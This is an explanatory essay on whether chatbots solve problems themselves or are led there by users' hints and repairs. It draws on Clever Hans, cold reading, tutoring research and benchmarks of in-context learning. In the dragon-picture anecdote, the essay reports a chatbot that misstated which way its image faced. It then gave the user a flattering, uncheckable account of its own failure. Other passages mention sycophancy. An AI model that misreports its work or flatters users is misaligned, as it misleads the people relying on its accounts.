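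Telling the models not to repeat a failed call didn't reduce repetition. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. In a trial with one model, deleting the failure altogether raised the share of failed actions that repeated an earlier one from 31% to 80%. That model always produced the most probable text, so restoring the old context led to the same call. A chatbot whose output includes some randomness could make a different call from the same context.

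These models are far smaller than the ones behind popular chatbots, and within each family the larger model showed a weaker effect. Gumaan declines to predict the size at which the effect would disappear. The result does show that a model can understand feedback and still fail to act on it.

### Error messages from programs

Programmers often correct their code without anyone telling them the answer, by running it, reading the error message and trying again. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) automated this with problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. They chose the 32 problems that four models had failed most often and gave each model up to ten attempts in Python and ten in Java.

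If a program crashed, the next prompt contained the error message. If it gave a wrong result, the prompt contained the failed test with the expected and actual outputs. If it ran too slowly, the prompt was a request for a faster algorithm.

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, kept improving over the ten rounds. The other two, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini, often stalled after one or two. DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the 32 problems in the original single-attempt test but about 69% of them within ten attempts.

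Some of that rise would have happened without error messages. Zhang and Kothari picked the problems because models had failed them, so a fresh attempt was likely to do better, and they made DeepSeek-R1's output more random for the repeated attempts. They did not compare error messages with retrying alone. In Cupiał and colleagues' experiment, retrying alone produced about half of the gain on programming problems.

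An error counted as fixed if the next version of the program passed more tests. In Python, DeepSeek-R1 fixed 60% of its wrong results and o4-mini 52%, compared with 29% for DeepSeek-V3 and 24% for GPT-4.1-mini. The four models together fixed only about one in five programs that ran too slowly. They fixed most crashes in Python (24 of 29) but few in Java (4 of 17).

The answers to Kambhampati's three questions are that a program wrote the prompts, the same program certified the results, and the prompts did add knowledge about the problem. But the expected output of one test reveals very little about how to solve the problem. Each problem had several hundred tests, so a model couldn't pass by copying one output into its program and had to work out why its method had produced the wrong result.

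On one problem, o4-mini's first program passed 98.3% of the tests and then gave 122 where the correct output was 118. The second passed 99.1%, and the third passed them all. Each revision made the program check more candidate values. o4-mini may have come to understand the problem better, or it may just have widened the search until it covered every case.

On another problem, all ten of DeepSeek-R1's attempts were too slow. It was asked for a faster algorithm but given no hint about which part was slow. By the sixth attempt, it had replaced the slow loop with another that took just as long in the worst case.

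## Clever Hans, cold reading and misplaced credit

Researchers in the hint experiments could read every message and see what it gave away. In everyday life, people who help a performer often don't notice they are helping, and they report in good faith that the performer had no help. Psychologists found a way to expose this mistake when they tested a horse, Clever Hans, long before chatbots existed.

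### The horse who watched the questioner

In 1904 a horse in Berlin called Hans seemed able to read, do arithmetic and recognise musical notes, answering questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, sincerely believed in him, and Hans also answered other people's questions, which seemed to rule out a trick.

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse with questions whose answers nobody present knew. To test reading, he had number cards shown so that only Hans could see them. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. Pfungst alternated these trials with others in which the questioner knew the answer, so that nobody could blame Hans's failures on tiredness or an unfamiliar set-up.

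| Task | Right when the questioner knew | Right when the questioner didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

In a spelling test, Pfungst knew the positions of only two letters on the horse's letter table, A and S, and Hans got only those two right.

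Tests with large blinders showed that Hans relied on seeing the questioner. He was right in 89% of 56 trials when he could see the questioner and 6% of 35 when he couldn't. In another 11 trials, he strained so hard to get a view that Pfungst couldn't tell whether he had seen the questioner. Earlier trials with smaller blinders show why such doubtful cases should be counted separately. Hans was right in 24% of 25 trials when he certainly couldn't see the questioner, and in 72% of 39 doubtful ones. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as unseen, which would make Hans right about 53% of the time without seeing the questioner.

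The signal was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped. Onlookers who didn't know about the movement never noticed it, but anyone who made it deliberately could get Hans to tap any number. According to the podcast Skeptoid, Pfungst also took the horse's place, tapping with his hand until he saw the other person's face change, and failed with only two of 25 people.

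Keeping the answer from the questioner wasn't always enough to rule out cues. When Pfungst asked on which weekday certain dates fell, Hans got 4 of 14 right, but his keeper was standing by and knew the weekdays for those four. Neither the keeper nor the horse knew the weekdays for more distant dates.

A questioner's expectations can also cause wrong answers. Von Osten thought that Hans could hear questions he only spoke inwardly, unless something such as lined ear-muffs blocked the sound. Hans answered correctly in all 28 trials in which von Osten expected him to hear, but wrongly in 19 of the 20 in which he didn't. Pfungst repeated the trials and got right answers even when the sound was supposedly blocked. People testing a chatbot therefore need the same precautions whether they expect it to fail or to succeed.

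The questioner did all the mathematics for Hans. A horse that taps upward from one will eventually reach the right number, so Hans only needed to know when to stop. A user who says "wrong" to a four-option question until one option is left supplies the answer in the same way von Osten did. But for longer answers such as graph colourings, a signal to stop can't explain how GPT-4 produced valid ones far more often than random guessing would have.

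Chat also leaves a transcript, which anyone can read to look for the message that gave the answer away. Nobody in Berlin could go back and check von Osten's head movements in this way. But the transcript won't include the conversations that the user abandoned.

### Facilitated communication

Around 1990, people in several countries took up a method called facilitated communication. A helper supported the hand or arm of someone who couldn't speak, often a person with autism, while that person typed. People whom nobody had known to be literate appeared to type fluent sentences. Some of the messages accused relatives of abuse, so it mattered who was writing them.

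In 1993 Douglas Wheeler, John Jacobson and colleagues published a test of 12 people with autism who typed with the support of nine helpers at a centre in New York State. The helpers believed that they were only steadying the typists' hands. The researchers showed the typist and the helper pictures of everyday objects, sometimes the same and sometimes different, and neither could see the other's picture. When the pictures differed, the typed word never named the object that only the typist had seen, and it often named the one the helper had seen.

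Showing the helper and the typist different pictures is a stronger test than showing the helper nothing. If the helper sees nothing and the typing fails, a defender can say that the helper's uncertainty upset the typist. If the helper sees a cup, the typist sees a shoe and the typed word is "cup", the word almost certainly came from the helper. The equivalent test for a chatbot would be to give its user a false answer and see whether the chatbot ends up giving that answer too. Experiments in which a simulated user pushes a wrong suggestion come close to this, and some models do adopt the suggestion.

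Wheeler's test showed who wrote the words, but it couldn't measure what the typists were able to do by themselves. Similarly, if a chatbot fails without its knowledgeable user, we can't credit it with that performance, though it may have other abilities. Hans, for example, could see movements that human observers missed.

### Fishing and stock statements

The commenter on Gelman's blog compared chatbot users to a psychic's clients, who supply information and then credit the psychic with it. Drawing information out of clients this way is called *fishing*. It is part of *cold reading*, which means using general statements and a stranger's reactions to seem to know the stranger. For example, the psychic says, "I'm sensing a name with a J," the client says it must be Uncle John, and the psychic then talks about John. Information passes from the client to the psychic, as it passed from von Osten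 to Hans, so a client who revealed nothing would get a much poorer reading.

The general statements work without any information from the client. In *AI Knows You Better Than You Think. That's a Problem*, Steven Gotlib describes a demonstration that the psychologist Bertram Forer published in 1949. Forer gave each of his 39 students a personality description supposedly written for them alone. All the descriptions were the same, adapted from a newsstand horoscope. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated the description's accuracy 4.26 on average. About 41% gave it full marks, and nobody gave it less than 2.

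The students were right that the sentences fitted them, but wrong to conclude that the sentences must therefore be about them in particular. In the terms used earlier for hints, a statement true of 90% of people carries about 0.15 bits of information about any one of them. A dozen such statements, if independent, carry less than 2 bits in total, even though together they feel like a description of one particular person.

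Ray Hyman, a psychologist who had studied cold reading, explained in a 1977 article why this happens. To understand anything, people have to fill gaps from their own memories and expectations. They do this even when there is no message, so the cold reader only has to make a plausible case and "the client will do the rest". In his advice to would-be cold readers, Hyman lists fishing and stock phrases as separate techniques, alongside confidence, flattery and telling clients what they want to hear.

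Fishing and stock statements need different tests. A tester can detect fishing by keeping the answer from the client, as Pfungst did with the questioner, and stock statements by giving one client's reading to another and seeing whether it fits just as well. A programmer who has prompted a chatbot eight times about a bug has reason to worry about fishing, while someone who asks a chatbot what sort of person they are has more reason to worry about stock statements.

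### Bjarnason's mechanical psychic

In July 2023 the web developer Baldur Bjarnason published *The LLMentalist Effect* on softwarecrisis.dev. He argued that the apparent intelligence of chatbots arises in the user's mind, through the same six steps that make a psychic's show work.

| Step | The psychic's show | The chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The audience selects itself | Mostly believers attend | Enthusiasts keep using it and sceptics stay away |
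| 2. Someone sets the scene | Dim lights, and a warning that spirits can be hard to hear | Hype, with "early days" and "hallucination" as ready excuses |
| 3. The field narrows | The psychic aims a likely-sounding remark at one row and waits for a reaction | Most users take an answer and leave, but some start a conversation |
| 4. The client is tested | A burst of questions sounds specific but would suit many people | The user takes a statistically likely reply as a response to them personally |
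| 5. Belief feeds on itself | The psychic adjusts each guess to the last reaction | The longer the user talks, the more convinced they become |
| 6. The client leaves impressed | The psychic must have powers | The chatbot must be able to reason |

In step 3, Bjarnason exempts the users this dispute is about, those who repeat variations of a prompt until they get the result they want. He thinks they are treating the chatbot as a mechanical tool and "never get pulled into" the effect. His argument concerns users who begin to talk to the chatbot as if to a person, while the blog commenter's concerned users who keep shaping its responses. Bjarnason's essay therefore has little bearing on the office-hours comparison, though critics might cite it in support. Someone who rerolls an answer twelve times can still give the machine too much credit, but because they misjudge the odds of getting a good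 answer rather than because they feel understood.

There is evidence that expectations matter as much as step 2 requires. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people walked through a virtual forest looking for other beings. The researchers had told them that the chance of meeting one was either 5% or 95%, but the forest was always empty. People reported more beings in mist than in clear air, but the odds they had been given made a bigger difference. Reinecke and colleagues see something similar in the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He told LaMDA that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, then asked whether that was true, so his question already contained the answer.

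Steps 1 and 2 are weak as evidence against chatbots, though. Enthusiasts also take up useful inventions first, and hype surrounds those as well.

In Step 5, Bjarnason gives his only account of how a chatbot could have picked up a psychic's methods, which he blames on preference training. The people who rank the answers are poorly paid, often know little about the subject and have no time to check facts, so he thinks they reward answers that sound right. A model trained on their rankings would learn to produce stock statements. He doesn't think anyone planned this, and he quotes the story of an astrologer who took his clients' satisfaction as proof of his skill until one of them was delighted with a horoscope he had cast incorrectly.

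Bjarnason's guess is reasonable for one kind of training, and sycophancy shows that models can learn to please users. But Bjarnason provides no transcripts and doesn't count how many replies are stock statements. Also, the training of reasoning models doesn't reward a confident tone if the final answer is wrong.

In *LLMs aren't very bright. Why are so many people fooled?* (2024), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the essay "Both damning and correct." He wrote that people who believe in language models "have played themselves". His own reason for thinking the models dim was that they often blunder and fail to check facts. That is a separate argument, and it arguably conflicts with the comparison to cold reading, since a good cold reader avoids saying anything that could turn out to be a blunder.

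### A sword, a 3D model and a dragon

In December 2025 a blogger replied to Bjarnason in Freethought Blogs' *A psychic's con*, mainly by describing how chatbots had helped with the blogger's unusual hobbies. The blogger was polishing a Japanese-style blade, and at the finer grits the surface looked as though it had been rubbed with chocolate. ChatGPT explained that polishers use very different stones on different kinds of steel, and it listed stones to try next. A human expert agreed about the steel on the phone the next day. Another time, the blogger couldn't divide a shape into three pieces in the 3D program Blender, and ChatGPT supplied commands that worked.

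The Blender story is better evidence than the polishing advice, because the user's goodwill can't affect whether a command divides the shape. The polishing advice is harder to assess because the blogger had already taken a class in the subject and put a good deal of metallurgy into the question. One reader commented that the blogger was doing a lot to guide the chatbot in useful directions, and that someone who fed it conspiracy theories would get worse replies.

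Another reader had studied cold reading and used it to persuade people that he had special abilities. When he later explained the trick, two of them refused to believe him. He recently had a different kind of experience with a chatbot, when he and his wife wanted a picture of a dragon flying to the right and pulling a sleigh. After at least five attempts the dragon still faced left, but when he asked, the chatbot said it faced right. He then told the chatbot to imagine a line from the dragon's eye through its snout and say which edge of the picture the line would hit. It answered that the line would hit the left edge and that the dragon therefore faced left.

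Cold reading couldn't have helped with this task, because anyone could see which way the dragon was facing. The question about the line supplied a method and left the model to apply it, much as Brixius did with tic-tac-toe. But the chatbot then gave a long account of why it had failed. It told the user that his instructions were exceptionally clear, that he had done nothing wrong, and that he had run into "constraint degradation under load". He accepted much of this as an insight into how the system works. The account was flattering and he had no way to check it, so this part of the conversation resembles a psychic reading much more than the part about the dragon does.

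### Answers chosen at random

Bjarnason attributes the illusion to a quirk of the human mind. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had earlier studied the same behaviour as a skill that conversation depends on. In the late 1950s he invited ten students to try what he described as a new form of psychotherapy. Each student explained a personal problem to a counsellor in another room and asked yes-or-no questions, which the counsellor answered at random. After each answer the student switched off the microphone and recorded what they made of it.

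The students took the answers as advice, and many said they saw at once what the counsellor had in mind. If an answer seemed odd or contradicted an earlier one, they looked for a reason. Sometimes they asked another question, and the new answer changed how they understood the old one. Garfinkel noticed that students who had worked harder to make sense of the answers tended to be more satisfied with them.

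A fair coin produces one bit per toss, but those bits carry no information about whether a student should change courses or break off an engagement. The students made up all the advice as they went along and thought they were receiving it. This is a purer case than Hans, because the students had no right answer to reveal.

Garfinkel didn't consider them foolish, because conversation is possible only if people assume that the other person means something and work out what. In the late 1960s he experimented with ELIZA, an early chatbot that used simple rules to turn a user's words into questions, and remarked that it supplied only half of each exchange. Understanding a conversation with ELIZA required studying the half that the person supplied.

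Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, has argued that people routinely make up for the shortcomings of machines, which he calls *repair*. On an old eight-digit calculator, dividing 7 by 11 and multiplying the result by 11 gives 6.9999996. The user reads this as 7 and would say that the calculator got it right. The calculator did nearly all the arithmetic, but the user knew to round the result. With a chatbot, repair can mean skipping an irrelevant paragraph, correcting a wrong date without thinking about it, or choosing the most sensible reading of a vague sentence. A user who does this may remember the repaired answer as the chatbot's own.

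A sympathetic reader repairs the chatbot's answer after it arrives, so comparing transcripts won't reveal the repair, and withholding the correct answer from the user won't prevent it. The remedy is to have something other than such a reader use the output. For example, when Zhang and Kothari ran their models' programs, the computer executed the code as written, without correcting faulty lines.

### Skilled users and their prompts

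Experts have more to contribute than Garfinkel's students, and may notice their contribution even less. In a 2025 newsletter, the psychologist Tom Stafford argued that people put intelligence into a model through many small choices about what to ask, what to try next, and when to be satisfied. They tend to forget a bad answer and try again at once. If the second answer is good, they remember the model as successful.

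His main example comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (2025), in which Scott Alexander tested how well OpenAI's o3 could identify where photographs were taken. One photo was a close-up of the Mekong river in Thailand. o3 guessed the Ganges first and ranked the Mekong fourth. When Alexander started a new conversation and added that the picture dated from 2008, o3 ranked the Mekong first, though it chose a spot more than a thousand miles from the correct one.

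Stafford compares this to *optional stopping*, where a scientist keeps collecting data until the result looks good. The date Alexander added was true and didn't name a river, so it was a small hint. But he added it because he knew the first answer was wrong, and he would presumably have stopped if o3 had begun with the Mekong. He told his readers all this, but many people don't. Stafford also points out that mediocre results are less likely to be shared, so users select results twice, once when they stop prompting and again when they decide what to share.

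Stafford also drew attention to the 1,100-word prompt, written by the journalist Kelsey Piper. Among other things, Piper told o3 to note which plants in a photo had grown wild and to consider whether they would look out of place in each candidate region. She said the prompt significantly improved the results, and Stafford took it as further evidence of how much human knowledge goes into an impressive answer.

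Nobody seems to have checked this for most of a year. Mentat's *The o3 GeoGuessr prompt* reports that Sean Goedecke then compared the long prompt with a single line telling the model to think carefully about where the picture was taken. He tested both on the same 200 images and models, and the single line did better.

Users can also give themselves too much credit. Piper's effort and knowledge were real, but they didn't improve accuracy in Goedecke's comparison. Stafford's general point still holds, because the choice of when to stop can matter even if the wording doesn't. But the work a user visibly puts in doesn't show how much they contributed. Measuring that contribution requires running the same task without the user's work.

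Stafford also cites the image experiment by Jahani and colleagues and concludes that better prompts contributed as much as the better model, though that even split depends on which change is counted first. He argues more convincingly that people misjudge models when they overlook the user's skill. Practised users overestimate how well a model works for most people, and beginners who can't reproduce what they have seen online underestimate it.

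### Predictions that no AI had made

*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people find a personal prediction convincing when they think it comes from an AI. The 238 participants answered questions about astrology and personality and played a simulated investment game. Each then received three predictions about their future behaviour as investors, attributed to an AI that had analysed their play, to astrology and to personality psychology. The researchers had invented all three predictions, and made them favourable for half the participants and unfavourable for the other half.

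People rated the validity of a favourable AI prediction at an estimated 5.1 on a seven-point scale. Predictions attributed to astrology scored 0.66 points lower, and those attributed to personality psychology scored about the same as the AI's. Good or bad news mattered more than the supposed source, with unfavourable predictions scoring 1.19 points lower. People who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI's. A combined score for reflective thinking and enjoyment of thinking made no significant difference to how valid people found the AI prediction, which fits Bjarnason's claim that intelligence is no protection.

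The link between belief in astrology and belief in AI may arise partly because some people give high marks to everything on a questionnaire. The experiment also involved no chatbot or conversation. It measured the effect of a label, and people can overrate a prediction labelled "AI" whether real AI systems are good or useless.

### Where the comparison fails, and where it holds

A psychic relies on what the client lets slip, what an assistant has found out about them beforehand, and what is true of most people. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of text about steel, Blender, tax law and many other subjects. If a psychic could reliably pass on that kind of knowledge, the client would benefit from it, whatever they believed about spirits.

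Bjarnason anticipates this objection. He grants that the training data are so large that a model has a response to almost anything, but insists that the responses are still "statistically generic". A psychic's statement is generic if it would suit nearly any client. The commands that divided the blogger's shape would be useless to someone with a question about tax, so they fail the swap test that Forer's descriptions passed. A model may calculate its replies from probabilities and still produce one that suits only a single question.

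The other difference is that strangers can check the work. A compiler, a set of hidden tests or a proof checker can test an answer without being influenced by a user's involuntary cues or wish to be impressed. Corrêa and colleagues' planning tasks used a check of this kind. Even a sceptical user can sometimes make such a check. In DevelopSense's *Experience report using ChatGPT to generate and analyze text* (2023), a software tester who compares ChatGPT to a mentalist counted 14 adverbs in a text. ChatGPT pointed out one that the tester had missed, bringing the correct total to 15. The tester still doubted that this was worth an hour's work, and observed that a mentalist's misses are harmless only while nothing depends on them.

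The comparison holds much better where the user is the only judge. The blogger who dismissed it also asked ChatGPT for an unsparing description of the blogger's own character, and called the result "brutal" and "true". Forer's students said much the same of their horoscope. A chatbot may have months of a user's messages to draw on, so its description could be far more specific than Forer's. To test this, a chatbot could describe ten users, and each user, or preferably their friends, could try to pick out the right description from the ten.

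Reminding users that they are talking to a program probably won't help much. The blogger thought chatbots' frequent reminders counted against Bjarnason. But Gotlib describes an experiment by the psychologist Gustav Kuhn, in which a performer used hidden electronics and some cold reading to appear to read volunteers' auras. Kuhn told half the audience that the performer was a magician using tricks, and many of them still believed the powers were genuine.

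Advice about personal conflicts has the same weakness, because the chatbot hears only the user's side of the story and the user decides whether the advice is good. But it isn't clear that a chatbot is worse than the alternatives. Ben Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* discusses a study that reported harm from chatbots that flattered users in such conflicts. The study compared them with chatbots that didn't flatter, and in one experiment the researchers told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Few people have a friend who would respond that way. Most would otherwise take the problem to a spouse, relative or colleague, who also hears one side and who Tappin suspects may flatter them even more than the chatbot does.

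## Tutoring and whether a correction carries over to new problems

The reader on Gelman's blog who compared prompting to office hours said that a student whom a teacher has coaxed to the right answer must still practise or reflect, or the help will be no use on the next problem. Teachers have long worried about this, and their ways of checking what a student has retained also work on chatbots.

### A square twice the size

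In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and an area of four square feet. He asks an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry how to draw one with twice the area. The boy suggests doubling the side, and Socrates' questions lead him to work out that this gives sixteen square feet. He then suggests a side of three feet, which gives nine, and admits he doesn't know. Socrates puts four of the original squares together, cuts each in half with a diagonal, and asks about the tilted square that the diagonals enclose. The boy counts four halves of two square feet each and agrees that this square has the required area of eight.

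Socrates drew the diagonal, which is the one idea the problem needs, so his hint nearly gave away the answer. Many of his questions also invited a simple yes. But the boy did the arithmetic, and once he had worked out his own two answers, he recognised that they were wrong.

Socrates concludes that the boy's soul already knew the answer before birth and only had to remember it. He also claims, more modestly, that the boy's new opinions are like a dream for now and will become knowledge if someone asks him the same things many times and in many ways. So Socrates didn't think one guided success was enough either. He could have tested the boy on the spot by asking for a square with half the area, made by joining the midpoints of the sides, but Plato doesn't have him try it.

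### The Topaze and Jourdain effects

Guy Brousseau, a French researcher on mathematics teaching, named two ways a lesson can seem to succeed when the pupil has learned little.

The *Topaze effect* takes its name from a 1928 play by Marcel Pagnol. The schoolmaster Topaze dictates a sentence about sheep to a weak pupil, who leaves off the plural endings because they are silent in French. Topaze pronounces the silent letters more and more heavily, until the pupil can spell the words correctly by writing down what he hears, without needing any grammar. In Brousseau's account, the teacher has the answer in mind from the start and keeps choosing easier questions with the same answer.

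A chatbot user can do the same without noticing, because each hint is only slightly more explicit than the last. In the grid puzzle, the model teacher reached the final stage of this process when it gave the rotation for every arm of the cross.

In the *Jourdain effect*, a teacher treats a student's ordinary response as a sign of advanced knowledge. It is named for a character in Molière who is delighted to hear from his philosophy teacher that he has been speaking prose all his life. In Brousseau's example, a child moves some yoghurt pots around, and the teacher announces that the child has discovered a Klein group, a structure from abstract algebra.

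A chatbot being tutored often introduces the impressive terms itself. If a child mentioned a Klein group unprompted, a teacher would have good reason to ask what else the child knew. The same term from a language model is much weaker evidence of understanding, since the model has learned from many algebra textbooks and can produce the term whether or not it can use the idea.

Both effects disappear if the teacher sets a new problem and keeps quiet. Topaze's pupil would leave off the plural endings again, and the child with the yoghurt pots couldn't say whether some other set of moves formed a group.

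### Help that shrinks

Good tutors also give a lot of help at first. In *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (1976), David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described how a tutor helped 30 children aged three to five build a pyramid from interlocking wooden blocks. The tutor simplified the task, kept the children's attention on it and pointed out pieces that didn't fit, but left each child to do as much as possible alone. Wood, Bruner and Ross called this help *scaffolding*. Later writers stressed that the tutor must withdraw it as the learner improves.

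This gives a rough way to read a long chat. If a user's corrections get more detailed until the answer is right, the user may be supplying the answer, as Topaze does in his dictation. If a user works through ten similar spreadsheet formulas in the same chat and has to explain less each time, the chatbot is using the earlier corrections.

Wood and colleagues also thought that learners must be able to recognise a solution before they can produce one without help. GPT-4 did not meet that condition on graph colouring in 2023, when it rejected nearly all of its own correct answers.

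### People often don't transfer either

The office-hours comparison can overstate how well people apply what they learn to new problems. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak tested this kind of transfer in 1980 with a medical puzzle. A patient has a tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about one person in ten thinks of this without help.

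In one of their experiments, students first memorised three stories. In one story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but mines on the roads to it would explode under a large force. The general splits the army into small groups, which arrive by different roads at the same time. The students then tried the medical puzzle. The researchers told some of them that one of the stories might help, and 92% of this group found the solution, compared with 20% of those who got no hint.

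The groups were small, with 12 and 15 students, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Nearly everyone who got the hint could apply the general's method to rays. Most of the others didn't think to use it, though they had memorised it minutes earlier. The hint contained nothing about tumours or armies and didn't identify the right story.

A model that fails to use an earlier correction may therefore lack the idea, or may have it but not apply it. A user can find out which by adding "the mistake I pointed out earlier may matter here". If the model then succeeds, it has used the earlier idea after a hint, as most of Gick and Holyoak's students did. It would be unfair to require unprompted transfer as proof of understanding from chatbots but not from people.

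### Worked examples in Blocks World

In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested transfer within a single context. They gave more help than a correction would, placing complete worked examples, with the reasoning for each step, before the problem.

The problems came from the easiest form of Blocks World, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a stated order. A solver only has to find the bottom block and put the others on top one by one. The results table shows accuracy on 261 of these problems.

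| Help in the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Example explaining why each move is allowed | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Method for any Blocks World problem | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Method for building a single stack | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

In Stechly and colleagues' results, the general method, which puts every block on the table and then rebuilds, gave GPT-4 most of the full improvement, and Claude did better with it than with the most specific prompt. These figures don't support their statement that only the most specific prompt came anywhere near the full improvement.

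Their evidence about size is stronger. The examples showed stacks of two and three blocks, while the test problems had stacks of up to 20. Accuracy dropped sharply with every prompt as the stacks grew, although a taller stack only requires repeating the same move more times.

A second experiment suggests that the individual steps weren't the difficulty. Five models correctly answered all 118 sums with two single-digit numbers and a single-digit answer. But GPT-4 Turbo failed on long chains of such sums, even after seeing worked examples. On a simpler task, tracking whether a coin was heads up, it carried the method further and stayed above 90% accuracy until the problems reached 31 steps.

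This evidence covers models from 2023 and 2024, which didn't reason at length before answering. Corrêa and colleagues tested newer models, and the best one solved most of its planning tasks when given worked examples from entirely different kinds of task.

### Learning new material from the context

A better test of learning uses material that no model could have seen in training. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 contexts of this kind, including the laws of a fictional country, an invented programming language and manuals for made-up products. The 1,899 tasks depend on this material, and a model solved fewer than 1% of them without it.

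With it, the ten models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. These were strong reasoning models at the time, but several generations have replaced them since.

These scores understate how much the models get right. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* explains that a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of the experts' requirements, about 17 per task. A model that met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 17 on only 24% of tasks. In one task, a user asked for a command to bypass a drone's safety checks for an urgent delivery. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the manual contained no such command. But its alternative left out the compulsory airspace request and the drone's number, so it met only two of the four requirements and got no credit.

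The models did worst on tasks where they had to discover a rule from data instead of applying one stated in the context. They solved 11.8% of those tasks on average. This matters for corrections because a user who fixes one mistake usually leaves the model to work out what else the correction applies to.

Better ways of organising the material haven't helped much. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve methods on the same tasks and found limited gains over giving the model the full text. It also traced 95.5% of some 17,500 requirements back to the task or its context, usually to an explicit statement, so most of what the models missed was in the text they were given. *CL-bench Life* (2026) used messier material, such as group chats and personal records, and the best of ten models solved 19.3% of its tasks.

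### Does experience help with the next problem?

CL-bench tests whether a model can use what it has just read. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested something closer to the commenter's claim, whether working on earlier problems makes a model better at later ones. (The two projects are separate, although they share an abbreviation.)

In one task, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The names in it are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The model can run up to 15 searches per question and scores more for using fewer. A model that works out the price rule on the third question can reuse it on the tenth. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

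A high score could simply mean that the model is good with databases. So the researchers ran every system twice, once with its earlier experience and once with its memory wiped before each question. They measured the share of the possible improvement that experience produced:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

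The best result across six kinds of task was close to that, a gain of 25.4% by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history left in its context. The model clearly learned in sales forecasting and in mapping radio signals, but hardly learned in poker, in a shared codebase or in forecasting disease from a series of clinical studies. A common failure was to reach a wrong conclusion early and keep it despite feedback.

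So something does carry over within a single context, at least for models from spring 2026. It is harder to say whether 25% is a poor result. According to Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, the project is still working on human scores for some of the tasks, and Gick and Holyoak's experiment is a reason not to assume that people would get close to 100%.

### Notes saved for later

Several systems try to carry lessons from one conversation to the next by having a model write its own notes and read them before the next problem.

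An early one, *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), keeps a file of strategies and code that the model updates as it works. On the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24, GPT-4o's success rate rose from about 10% to 99% because it wrote a program that searches through the combinations, saved it, and reused it on new sets of numbers. No user suggested this. A student who noticed that the problems could be solved this way would deserve credit for it, even though the program did all the arithmetic.

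Agentic Context Engineering, or ACE, extends this approach. After each problem, it adds or revises individual entries in a collection of lessons, because repeatedly rewriting the whole collection tends to lose details. The ACE paper reports gains of about 10% on tasks for AI agents.

Asawa and colleagues compared ACE and two other kinds of notes with keeping the whole history. One was a notepad that the model edited itself, and the other was Mem0, a program that automatically extracts memories and retrieves those that seem relevant. The table shows the gain from experience.

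| Model | Whole history | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | – | – |

The results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that plain history beats dedicated memory systems. Plain history beat ACE, which also cost more than three times as much to run, but Mem0 did as well as the history, and Gemini did slightly better with notes than with the history. Many of these differences are within the margin of error.

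Notes can fail by recording a coincidence as a rule or keeping an outdated fact, but they may also help a model apply a lesson to new problems. Sonnet's notepad was the best system at carrying knowledge over to the first problem after the task changed, before any new feedback, though it adapted less well after that.

Newer systems give the model more control over what to keep. *Context Language Models* (Koh, 2026) treats the whole context as a file the model can edit freely. Written instructions for managing the file, improved over repeated trials, raised accuracy by up to 35.9 points on problems not used in those trials.

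### Practising a board game

Until recently, taking notes didn't help models at all in one well-known test of practice. The research group Epoch AI has models play a board game called Earthborne Rangers. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the game is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised it. The models get the rulebook, a list of the cards and a map, and are encouraged to take notes and learn from mistakes. When Epoch AI first reported results in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement across 30 playthroughs. They scored far below an expert human, who got 20 points out of 21.

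That result is already out of date. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improve substantially over ten playthroughs. No teacher corrects them between games, so whatever they learn comes from their own play and notes.

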